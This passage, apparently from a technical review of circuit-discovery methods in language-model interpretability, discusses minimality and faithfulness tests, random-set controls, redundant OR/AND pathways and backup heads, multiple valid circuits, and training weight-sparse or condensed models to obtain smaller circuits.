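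Suppose a circuit has 50 edges, so each test uses a significance level of 0.1%. An edge that beats 850 of 1,000 added edges counts as unnecessary, because an edge that really beat 90% would almost never score that low. An edge that beats 880 passes, because an edge that really beat 90% would score that low about 2% of the time, which is above the 0.1% level.

This test doesn't require the researcher to choose K, and Shi and colleagues suggest that it could also replace the arbitrary threshold in ACDC. The researcher still has to choose the 90% figure and how to draw random paths, but both are easier to state in advance than a separate K for every head.

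Unlike Wang and colleagues, they always test an edge with the rest of the circuit intact. If two edges back each other up, each may therefore appear unnecessary, and a circuit can fail the test because it includes both, as a complete circuit should.

### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues ran this test and two others on six published circuits. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit outscores the full model on about half of the examples (40% to 60% counts as ideal). The result depends only on which score is higher, so a circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one that scores far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest passes.

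The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining model's score with the full model's on each example. If the circuit contains every component the model uses for the task, the two sets of scores should be statistically independent.

Two of the six circuits are in models compiled from known programs. A third, the induction circuit, continues repeated text in a two-layer model. The other three perform the names, greater-than and docstring tasks from earlier sections.

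| Circuit | Equivalence (share of examples where the circuit outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list (compiled) | Pass | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Symbol frequency (compiled) | Pass | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| Two names | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.00) | Fail |
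| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |

The paper shows these results as ticks and crosses. A tick must mean that the circuit passed the test, although the caption says it means that the test rejected the null hypothesis. The null hypothesis in all three tests describes an ideal circuit, so if the caption were right, the compiled circuits, which have a tick for every test, would have failed them all. The p-values also contradict the caption. The induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.67, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis, while the names circuit has a cross with a p-value of 0.01.

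The reported results for the docstring circuit conflict. According to the main text, it passes the minimality test, but according to the appendix, only the induction circuit and the compiled ones pass, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from the random ones. If the appendix is right, three of the four circuits from trained models failed all three tests.

Shi and colleagues also deleted edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The greater-than circuit lost about 50% of its edges, and the names circuit about 20%, with little change in faithfulness. The paper's introduction describes this as removing 20% from two circuits. This is better evidence that edges are unnecessary than testing each edge separately, because the edges were removed together. Some of them could still be backups, though, since a circuit can be faithful without its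 backups.

### Passing because the test found nothing

A circuit passes the minimality test when the test detects no unnecessary edge, so a less sensitive test is easier to pass. Having too little data makes the test less sensitive, which helps a researcher who wants to show that a circuit is minimal, whereas in science too little data usually makes a finding harder to publish.

The table shows how many added edges a real edge must beat in the hypothetical circuit of 50 edges. The requirement is always supposed to be 90%.

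| Added edges drawn | Number the real edge must beat to pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 1,000 | about 870 | 87% |
| 10,000 | about 8,900 | 89% |

With ten draws, an edge no better than a typical random one would pass more than half the time. The Bonferroni correction also makes passing easier, because it reduces false discoveries, and a discovery in this test is an unnecessary edge. A stricter correction therefore flags fewer of the circuit's edges as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues drew enough edges that neither effect matters much.

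They acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. This leaves some doubt about the induction circuit's pass on the independence test, because the dataset for that task has only 40 sequences and a moderate dependence between the two sets of scores could easily go undetected. Sheng and Fu warn in their 2026 study of circuit comparisons that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish equivalence.

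Drawing more random paths doesn't help if the added edges are a poor standard of comparison. Shi and colleagues assume that a random path is irrelevant to the task. In the small docstring model, removing an added edge changed almost nothing, so a circuit edge could pass the test with only a tiny effect. They say this is why they could still delete some edges from this "minimal" circuit without affecting its faithfulness. In a larger model, random paths may sometimes run through components that matter to the task, so an edge with the same small effect could fail.

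When a circuit is small enough, researchers can test every subset of its edges instead of comparing it with chance. Senthil Kumar did this in August 2026 for 19 circuits with at most 13 edges, testing 5,952 subsets in total. The circuits that were exactly minimal had a median of three edges, while those with removable edges had a median of 6.5. In the worst case, the search had kept 12 edges where three were enough.

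The same study shows why tests of single edges are less reliable for larger circuits. When edges were tested alone, every edge in circuits with up to eight edges had an effect above the study's threshold, but no edge in the largest docstring circuit did. Testing that circuit's edges one at a time might suggest that all of them are unnecessary, although removing them all would leave no circuit. Senthil Kumar notes that edges below the threshold may still have smaller or joint effects.

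### Beating random sets of the same size

Many studies compare the whole circuit with a size-matched random control, a randomly chosen set with the same number of components, instead of testing each component. If any 100 edges reproduced the behaviour about as well as the 100 that a search returned, there would be nothing special about the search's selection. Better performance than random sets shows that the circuit's particular components matter, at least as a group.

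A circuit that outperforms random sets of the same size may still contain unnecessary components. Suppose a behaviour needs 10 of a model's 1,000 components and the rest contribute nothing. A researcher reports a circuit of 100 components that includes the necessary 10 and 90 useless ones. A random set of 100 contains all 10 necessary components about once in 15 billion draws, so the circuit will outperform any random set the researcher is likely to draw. Even a circuit of 740 components, 730 of them useless, would outperform about 95% of random sets of the same size.

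A circuit can also beat its random control while explaining little. In the code-model study, some circuits that did so closed only 1% of the gap between two prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 Pythia circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. For any one circuit, this result supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that it outperforms at least 97% of random edge sets of that size.

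These random sets were a weak baseline. They consisted of edges drawn uniformly from the whole graph, with no requirement that the edges connect, and an edge is useless if no signal reaches it. In the largest model, where a typical circuit has 2.6% of the edges, a random set of that size contains all three edges of a given three-edge path about once in 57,000 draws. Shi and colleagues build their random circuits from complete paths between input and output, which makes the comparison fairer.

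The Pythia circuits also contained many unnecessary edges. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the circuits for different word frequencies recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The comparison with random sets did not reveal that the remaining edges added so little.

Adding edges to a partial circuit is a more revealing control. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with only the universal core, the edges selected in all five word-frequency conditions. This core recovered 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. Adding the edges found in just one condition raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1–3%.

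So the edges found in one condition can be useful but become unnecessary once the edges shared by most conditions are present. Wang and colleagues introduced K to handle this situation. The remaining edges look important as a group if K contains the shared edges that serve the same function, but they look unnecessary if K is empty. Both results are correct, and a paper that reports only one is incomplete.

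### Removing the circuit instead of running it

Random controls can also test whether a model needs a circuit. The researcher removes the circuit from the full model, removes a random set of the same size from another copy, and compares the damage. Senthil Kumar did this for circuits in models given extra training to concentrate each behaviour in fewer edges.

| Task | Intact model | Without the circuit | Without a random set of the same size |
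|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On the last two tasks, the damage depends almost entirely on which edges are removed. On the agreement task, removing the random set lowers the score by 0.12, so nearly a quarter of the circuit's effect (0.52) might come from the number of edges removed.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuits behind the distinction between living and non-living things, applies the test to the highest-ranked edges. Removing the top 20 lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other, non-overlapping sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. The paper infers that the identified edges are necessary, but the result shows only that the 20 contain something necessary. A single indispensable edge among 19 useless ones would produce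 the same result. The perfect scores of Bayat Makou and colleagues on this kind of test have the same limit. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others, but that doesn't show that every edge in the circuit is necessary.

### How the choice of random sets changes the verdict

Shi and colleagues chose the random sets of edges in two ways. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did significantly more damage than removing a random set of the same size drawn only from edges outside the circuit. When they drew the random sets from the whole model instead, the docstring circuit no longer passed this test.

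The likely reason is that sets drawn from the whole model can include some of the circuit's own edges. Conmy and colleagues count 37 edges in the docstring circuit, out of 1,377 in the model. A set of 37 edges drawn uniformly at random from the model would include one of the circuit's edges on average, and about 63% of such sets would include at least one. If losing one important edge is enough to break the behaviour, removing many of these random sets will do as much damage as removing the circuit. Both comparisons are legitimate. Drawing from outside the circuit tests whether the circuit's edges matter more than the rest, while drawing from the whole model tests whether removing the same number of random edges would do as much damage.

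Shi and colleagues found that, for the names and greater-than circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with values from a corrupted sentence, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

The random circuits also varied in size. The names and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size can easily miss edges the behaviour needs. For a behaviour that depends on 30 particular edges, only about 4% of uniformly drawn sets containing 90% of the edges include them all. The result is good evidence that these circuits are not arbitrary, but they could still contain many useless edges.

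Pooling controls of different sizes can reverse a result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) analysed circuits in 7,561 defensible ways and measured how often two analyses led to different claims about the model. The claims differed in 73% of pairs for the discovered circuits and in 68% for random sets of matching sizes. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the discovered circuits were less stable than random ones.

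The paper rejects that reading because the larger random sets touched every component, so they all led to the same claim and counted as perfectly stable. A typical head or MLP block in GPT-2 small has about 400 of the graph's 32,491 edges, so a random set of 1,000 edges would include about 13 of them. At smaller sizes, where the random sets did not all lead to the same claim, the discovered circuits were more stable than random sets of the same size.

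Sheng and Fu match their random controls to the circuit by both size and layer. A uniformly drawn set may perform worse than a circuit simply because most of the set's components are in layers that have little to do with the task. Drawing the control from the same layers as the circuit removes that advantage, so if the circuit still performs better, the choice of components within those layers matters, though the circuit could still include many it doesn't need.

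## Redundant components and the existence of several small circuits

Suppose a model can output the right name through either of two identical paths, A and B, and runs both. A circuit containing only one of these paths is faithful, and removing any part of it makes it fail, so it is subset-minimal. Two researchers could therefore publish minimal circuits for the same behaviour that share no edges, without either having made a mistake. But neither circuit fully describes the intact model. A complete circuit must include both paths, because the model still outputs the right name after losing one of them. That circuit is not minimal, since it also works with either path removed.

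### AND, OR and additive combinations

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* calls this arrangement an OR gate. It distinguishes OR gates from AND gates, which need all their inputs, and from additive gates, where each input contributes separately. The researchers built a toy version of each, with two attention heads feeding one component. If x is the sum of the heads' outputs, the component computes max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and x for the additive gate. Both heads output 1, except in the additive gate, where the second outputs 1.5.

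| Heads still running | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most searches start with the full model running normally and remove signals, which is called noising. When two heads form an OR gate, removing either one alone changes nothing. EAP scores each edge in the intact model, so it gives both heads a score near zero and misses the gate. ACDC deletes the first head it tests, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. A learned mask also keeps one head, and its starting values determine which.

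Denoising starts from the bottom row, where the model runs on the corrupted sentence, and restores signals. Restoring either head of the OR gate brings back the full output, so both look important. Restoring only one head of the AND gate has no effect, so neither looks important when tested alone.

The researchers therefore run both the noising and denoising searches and compare the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do. For ACDC, they measure how much the KL divergence rises when an edge is removed on the original sentence and how much it rises when the edge is restored on the corrupted one, then compare the sum with the threshold τ. Running both searches takes at most twice as much compute as running one.

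The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising returns 100 edges and denoising returns 60, at least 40 edges must get the AND label, whatever they do in the model. The researchers give both circuits the same number of edges, which roughly minimised the mislabelling they measured on three tasks.

These gates show how minimality and completeness conflict. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every additive edge, every AND edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage also contains every additive edge, but it includes every OR edge and only one edge from each AND gate. For example, an invented behaviour might have two AND gates of two edges each, three OR gates of four edges each, and five additive edges.

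| Circuit | AND edges | OR edges | Additive edges | Total | Number of such circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 64 |
| Smallest whose removal does the most damage | 2 | 12 | 5 | 19 | 4 |
| All the edges involved | 4 | 12 | 5 | 21 | 1 |

All 64 of the 12-edge circuits are cardinally minimal, so even the strictest definition of minimality does not single out one of them. Two circuits that differ at every OR gate share nine of their 15 combined edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.6. The rule also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. If an AND gate were an input to an OR gate, the smallest faithful circuit could omit the AND gate.

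In GPT-2 small, on the sentences about two names, the researchers removed one edge from pairs labelled AND, OR or additive. For the AND pair, the effect on the output fell from 0.50 to at most 0.04. For the OR pair, it stayed at 0.27 or 0.28. For the additive pair, it fell from 0.65 to 0.32 or 0.36, about half, as expected if each edge contributes separately.

This pattern is partly a result of the labeling. The researchers labeled an edge OR only if noising did not detect it, so removing that edge alone was bound to have little effect. Removing both OR edges reduced the effect to zero, which is more informative.

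Combining the searches also made circuits more complete. Removing 1,000-edge circuits from GPT-2 small reduced accuracy on the names task to 39% for EAP's ordinary circuit and 26% for the combined one. For ACDC the figures were 40% and 33%, and for Edge Pruning 32% and 26%. Denoising alone gave 29%, 34% and 27%, so it accounts for most of the improvement, but its circuits were less faithful.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Across 30 random seeds, two 1,000-edge circuits differed on about 90 fewer edges for Edge Pruning and 22 fewer for ACDC. This suggests that some of the instability in circuit discovery comes from arbitrary choices between interchangeable edges. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't identify XOR gates, in which components cancel each other.

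In the names circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a head that attends to the previous word.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are a related case. These heads do little while the main name movers are working, but start copying the name when researchers ablate the main ones. When McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated important heads, other heads compensated in the same way, which they called the hydra effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work as evidence of built-in redundancy.

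Self-repair makes important heads look less important than they are. Suppose a name mover head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and its backup adds 0.1. When a researcher ablates the name mover, the backup's contribution rises to 1.5, so the total falls from 2.1 to 1.5. The measured effect is 0.6, less than a third of what the name mover contributed.

A backup component does almost nothing in the intact model, unlike the heads in an OR gate, which are both always active. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants to delete a behaviour from a model has to remove the backups too, but someone explaining an ordinary answer may be able to ignore them.

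Backups also create a problem for faithfulness tests. These tests ablate everything outside the circuit, and ablation activates backups. A search could drop the main name movers, keep the backups, and return a faithful and minimal circuit made of heads that contribute little in the intact model. Comparing each head's contribution in the circuit with its contribution in the full model can detect this. In the example above, the backup would contribute 1.5 in the circuit and 0.1 in the full model.

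### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Researchers can list all the faithful circuits in a very small network, though not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and checked whether it got all the answers right.

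The network has only 18 connections, yet 85 circuits had zero error. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

There are so many interpretations because a neuron's activation is a continuous number, while a logic gate's output is 0 or 1. To treat a neuron as a gate, one has to choose a cut-off that separates the activations counted as 0 from those counted as 1. In a second XOR network, one neuron counted as NAND (false only if both inputs are true) with a cut-off of −0.003, and as NOR (true only if both inputs are false) with a cut-off of 0.321. Both choices led to valid explanations of the whole circuit. The large total therefore includes different descriptions of the same neurons as well as different sets of neurons.

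As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have less spare capacity per task than these networks do.

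Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

A minimality requirement can greatly reduce the number of faithful circuits, because many of them may differ only in components that do nothing. For example, if a model has a two-edge path and a three-edge path joined by OR, along with ten edges that have no effect, then adding any of those ten edges to a faithful circuit leaves it faithful but not minimal.

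| Requirement | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 11,264 |
| Subset-minimal | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 |

Subset-minimality excludes circuits with unneeded components and leaves the two real alternatives. Cardinal minimality then excludes the second path because it has one more edge, although the model uses both. Méloux and colleagues object to this last step, asking whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. Choosing a single small circuit also doesn't settle what its neurons compute. One of the 12 sparsest circuits in the second XOR network had 24 valid interpretations.

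### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They found one circuit for the names task with DiscoGP, the learned-mask method of Yu and colleagues, and then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing edges:

λ · (expected number of reused edges) / (number of edges in the graph).

The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the graph. Both gave the right name every time with everything else set to zero. They share only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to chance. But two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the circuits share about twice as many as expected by chance, despite the penalty. Some edges may therefore be hard to replace, but most clearly aren't needed in both circuits.

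This is good evidence that neither circuit is the only one that can do the task, but weaker evidence that the intact model runs two independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 93% of the second circuit's edges, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance for a choice between two names. If the circuits were separate paths and either was enough for the task, the model should have continued to work. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or edges outside both circuits interfere with the second one.

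The search method may also contribute to the result. DiscoGP favors circuits whose removal breaks the model, and it adjusts about 32,000 gates until the right name scores above the wrong one, so it might assemble a working circuit from parts that the full model uses differently. Chen and colleagues report that other discovery methods also return several circuits with little overlap, so the result doesn't depend on DiscoGP alone.

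They then found 20 circuits for the task. As they found more, the set of edges that appear in at least one circuit kept growing, and the set that appear in all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, but the search could still find good circuits after they ruled out any one of the three. They attribute this to how fast the number of possible circuits grows with a model's size, which makes it likely that several sparse ones work.

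### Circuits that differ by word frequency

Chen and colleagues forced their circuits to differ, but Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that an ordinary search can return different circuits when only word frequency changes. They searched five Pythia models under five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed sample) on three separately generated datasets, which gave 75 circuits. They used one threshold per model.

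In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than those for common words, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. This suggested that the models might handle rare and common words differently. To test whether the difference mattered, the researchers added the edges found only in one band to the universal core, the edges shared by all five conditions, and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others.

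| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

Edges found only with rare words helped almost as much with common words, and edges found only with common words helped almost as much with rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", since the circuits look specialised but do not act that way. The ratio of the two gains is higher in the largest model than in the smallest, but the gap between them is 0.023 in both. The ratio is higher only because the largest model's core works so badly alone that the added edges make a much bigger difference,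 so it doesn't mean that edges transfer better in larger models.

Repeating the search within one band showed the same pattern. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from a band, but a circuit found on one dataset worked about as well on the others. Of the edges found in only one band, 1–2% appeared in all three repeats, compared with 57–82% of the universal core.

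The universal core was too small to do the task well, but in the four larger models, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions performed nearly as well as the full circuits. The heads that implement the known copying mechanism were concentrated in the universal core. Some attend to the previous word, and others use that information to find the earlier passage and copy what came next.

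In a further test that didn't rely on circuits, the researchers took the residual stream from a prompt in one band and put it into a prompt from another, at the position where the model predicts the next word. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activations at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between bands. The transplant worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model, where the stream probably already contains the answer. The result therefore shows that the models represent the answer in a common format across bands, but not that the same steps produced it.

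### Could the tests have found two mechanisms?

Finding no difference means little if the tests would have missed a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven of the models learned both rules.

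In six of those seven models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different parts. Removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memory, and removing the MLP blocks there did the opposite. The researchers then ran their usual search and tests on these six.

| Comparison | Edge overlap | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different datasets | 0.789 | nearly 100% |
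| Different rules | 0.211 | 58% |

The test compared each rule's answer with the other's, so guessing would score 50%, and 58% is close to that. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests can distinguish two mechanisms when the difference is large. However, the researchers selected models in which the two rules were cleanly separated, and the tests might fail to detect subtler differences in a model trained on ordinary text.

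The copying task has the same rule for rare and common words, so there was little reason to expect a second mechanism. It is therefore good for showing that different circuits can reflect the same computation, but poor for estimating how often this happens. The search also makes one decision per edge for all positions in the text, so it can't detect whether two bands use the same edge at different positions or send different signals through it.

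A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, gave similar results. Edges from one band gave 94–99% as much benefit on the other bands, and the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time.

However, circuits for the same task don't always transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on different variants of one task, using 600 prompts for each search and 200 for each test. Circuits from one variant often failed on another. On the names task, all three models had pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. The paper treats this as its best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Failed transfer is better evidence than a difference in edges, but it could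 also occur if the variants share most of a mechanism and differ in a few edges that each one needs.

### Which circuit is the mechanism?

One answer is to prefer the smallest faithful circuit, as the simplest explanation and the easiest to check. This works well if a behaviour contains only AND gates and additive edges, because a fully faithful circuit then needs all of them. With OR gates, preferring small circuits means choosing between real parts of the model by their length. The three-edge names circuit gives good reason to doubt that the smallest circuit is the mechanism. A path of three edges passes through only two components, too few for the several stages that Wang and colleagues traced through 26 heads. If the smallest circuit were the mechanism, those stages would have to be irrelevant, but ablating them affects the behaviour.

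Another answer is the union of all the sufficient circuits. This fits the OR example, and it is the only one of these answers that predicts what happens when someone removes a single path. The work on logic gates supports it, since restoring the missing OR edges made circuits more complete. But the union may keep growing as more circuits are found. Twenty circuits of about 1,200 edges could cover as many as 24,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,500 edges, which is too many to explain much. This answer also assumes that the intact model uses every circuit in the union. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results don't establish this and that testing it would require ablating several circuits. If two circuits are alternatives, the model should still do the task after losing either one and fail only after losing both.

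Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. The best support for this stable core is their own finding that it performed nearly as well as the full circuits and contained the known copying heads. Stability doesn't prove that an edge is necessary, though. ACDC normally tests edges in a fixed order, so if four edges can replace each other, it deletes the first three and keeps the fourth. It may do this in every run, and the fourth edge would then look stable even though the model could do without it. Varying the order between runs would expose such edges.

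A stable core may also contain parts that the model needs for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, whereas circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. An attention head that appears in every copying circuit might also appear in every arithmetic circuit.

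That result also supports the more modest view that a circuit is a summary whose content depends on the method. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic version of this view, in which an explanation only has to predict or control the model's behaviour and several can be acceptable at once. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

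Circuits depend on the method used to find them, but they aren't arbitrary. They outperform random sets of edges, and transfer tests can separate two rules that a model implements in different places. The pragmatic view also gives a reason to reject some circuits, because two equally faithful circuits can lead to different predictions about the intact model. In the example of two identical paths, a researcher who believes path A is the whole mechanism will wrongly predict that deleting it stops the model from finding the name.

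## Training models to have smaller circuits

The comparisons so far kept the model fixed and changed the search, the unit or the test. Researchers can also run one search on models trained in different ways, which shows how much circuit size depends on the weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), with small transformers whose weights are almost all zero. In August 2026, Senthil Kumar gave existing models extra training that concentrates one behaviour in fewer edges.

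### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has a direct connection to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and removed most of these connections during training:

1. Take an ordinary training step, which can change every weight.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. The share kept is the same in every matrix.
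3. Repeat, lowering that share from 100% to its final value over about the first half of training.

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A weight that was set to zero can return if a later step moves it far enough from zero.

Their nodes are very small. Each is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one number that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string.

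To find each circuit, they learned a mask with a gate for every node, and set the removed nodes to their average activations over the training text. The search minimised the task loss plus a fixed penalty for each open gate, then adjusted the number of open gates until the circuit just reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 86%. They tuned the search separately for every model and task, using 256 pruning runs for each combination. They also rescaled each circuit's final logits before measuring its loss, but they aren't sure this step is justified.

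### A 16-fold difference in edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python text about equally well. At any target loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model depends on the circuit's nodes.

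Part of the 16-fold gap may come from measuring circuit size by counting edges. Suppose a circuit has ten neurons that each read from the same 40 channels. In a dense model, these 50 nodes have 400 edges. In a model where only one weight in 20 is nonzero, the same 50 nodes have about 20 edges.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that pruning image classifiers reduced the number of weights in their circuits but not the number of nodes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained vision transformers, retrained them to recover accuracy, and looked for the nodes behind each model's decisions about one class of image. The circuits had about three times fewer weights than the original model's after 70% pruning, and about nine times fewer after 90%. Removing the same share of weights everywhere would give factors of 3.3 and 10. However, the pruned models' circuits had slightly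 more nodes. The original model's circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes on average, and those of the main pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

That result doesn't carry over directly to the OpenAI models, which were sparse for much of their training and so could learn different computations. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the difference doesn't come only from counting edges, though 16-fold may overstate it when size is measured in nodes.

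Other training choices affect circuit size. Gao and colleagues report that training on more text made their sparse models better at predicting Python but generally made the circuits larger.

### How one model closes a string

The clearest example is the circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
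2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Few published circuits are described so completely. But Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, which they chose because the circuits seemed simple. They spent about a day on each and removed by hand some unnecessary nodes that the search had kept.

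Another of the three circuits, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, led to a testable prediction. The model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. A long enough nested list should therefore dilute the average and make the model treat the list as flat. The full sparse model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the circuit describes the model than the circuit's low loss is, because the search for the circuit did not optimize for behavior on such lists.

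### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little when most of the numbers are zeros scattered at random. For a model of fixed total size, more zeros give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues couldn't get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

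The authors don't expect to train frontier models this way, so they also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP block they placed a bridge, which consists of an encoder f that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder g that turns them back. If h_d and h_s are the two models' activations at the same point, training reduces

error(f(h_d), h_s) + error(g(h_s), h_d),

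summed over all the bridges. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and trains them to give the same predictions as the dense model. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each block. To save computation, training covers only hybrids that switch once.

They tested the bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark from "double" to "single" and passed the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit on the other task, choosing between a colon and a new line, had a weaker effect.

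This shows that the dense model has a direction in its activations that corresponds to the sparse channel and influences the answer. It doesn't show that the dense model computes the answer in the same steps as the sparse model. The researchers chose both channels by hand and call these results preliminary.

### Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar's method starts from an existing language model. It freezes the weights and adds a low-rank adapter, a set of small trainable matrices that adjust the frozen ones. The aim is to

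minimise the number of edges, subject to: accuracy ≥ full accuracy − 0.05, and perplexity ≤ 1.05 × original perplexity.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the second condition is there to protect its general ability. The method works in rounds:

1. Score the remaining edges with EAP-IG and cut the lowest-scoring 30%.
2. Train the adapter to bring the circuit's predictions close to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.
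3. Check the accuracy of both the circuit and the whole adapted model on held-out prompts, and the whole model's perplexity on 320 prompts of several kinds, including code and mathematics.
4. If any check fails, undo the round and try a cut half as large, down to 5%.

Step 2 uses the original model's predictions instead of the correct answers because an adapter trained on the answers could relearn the task through the remaining edges.

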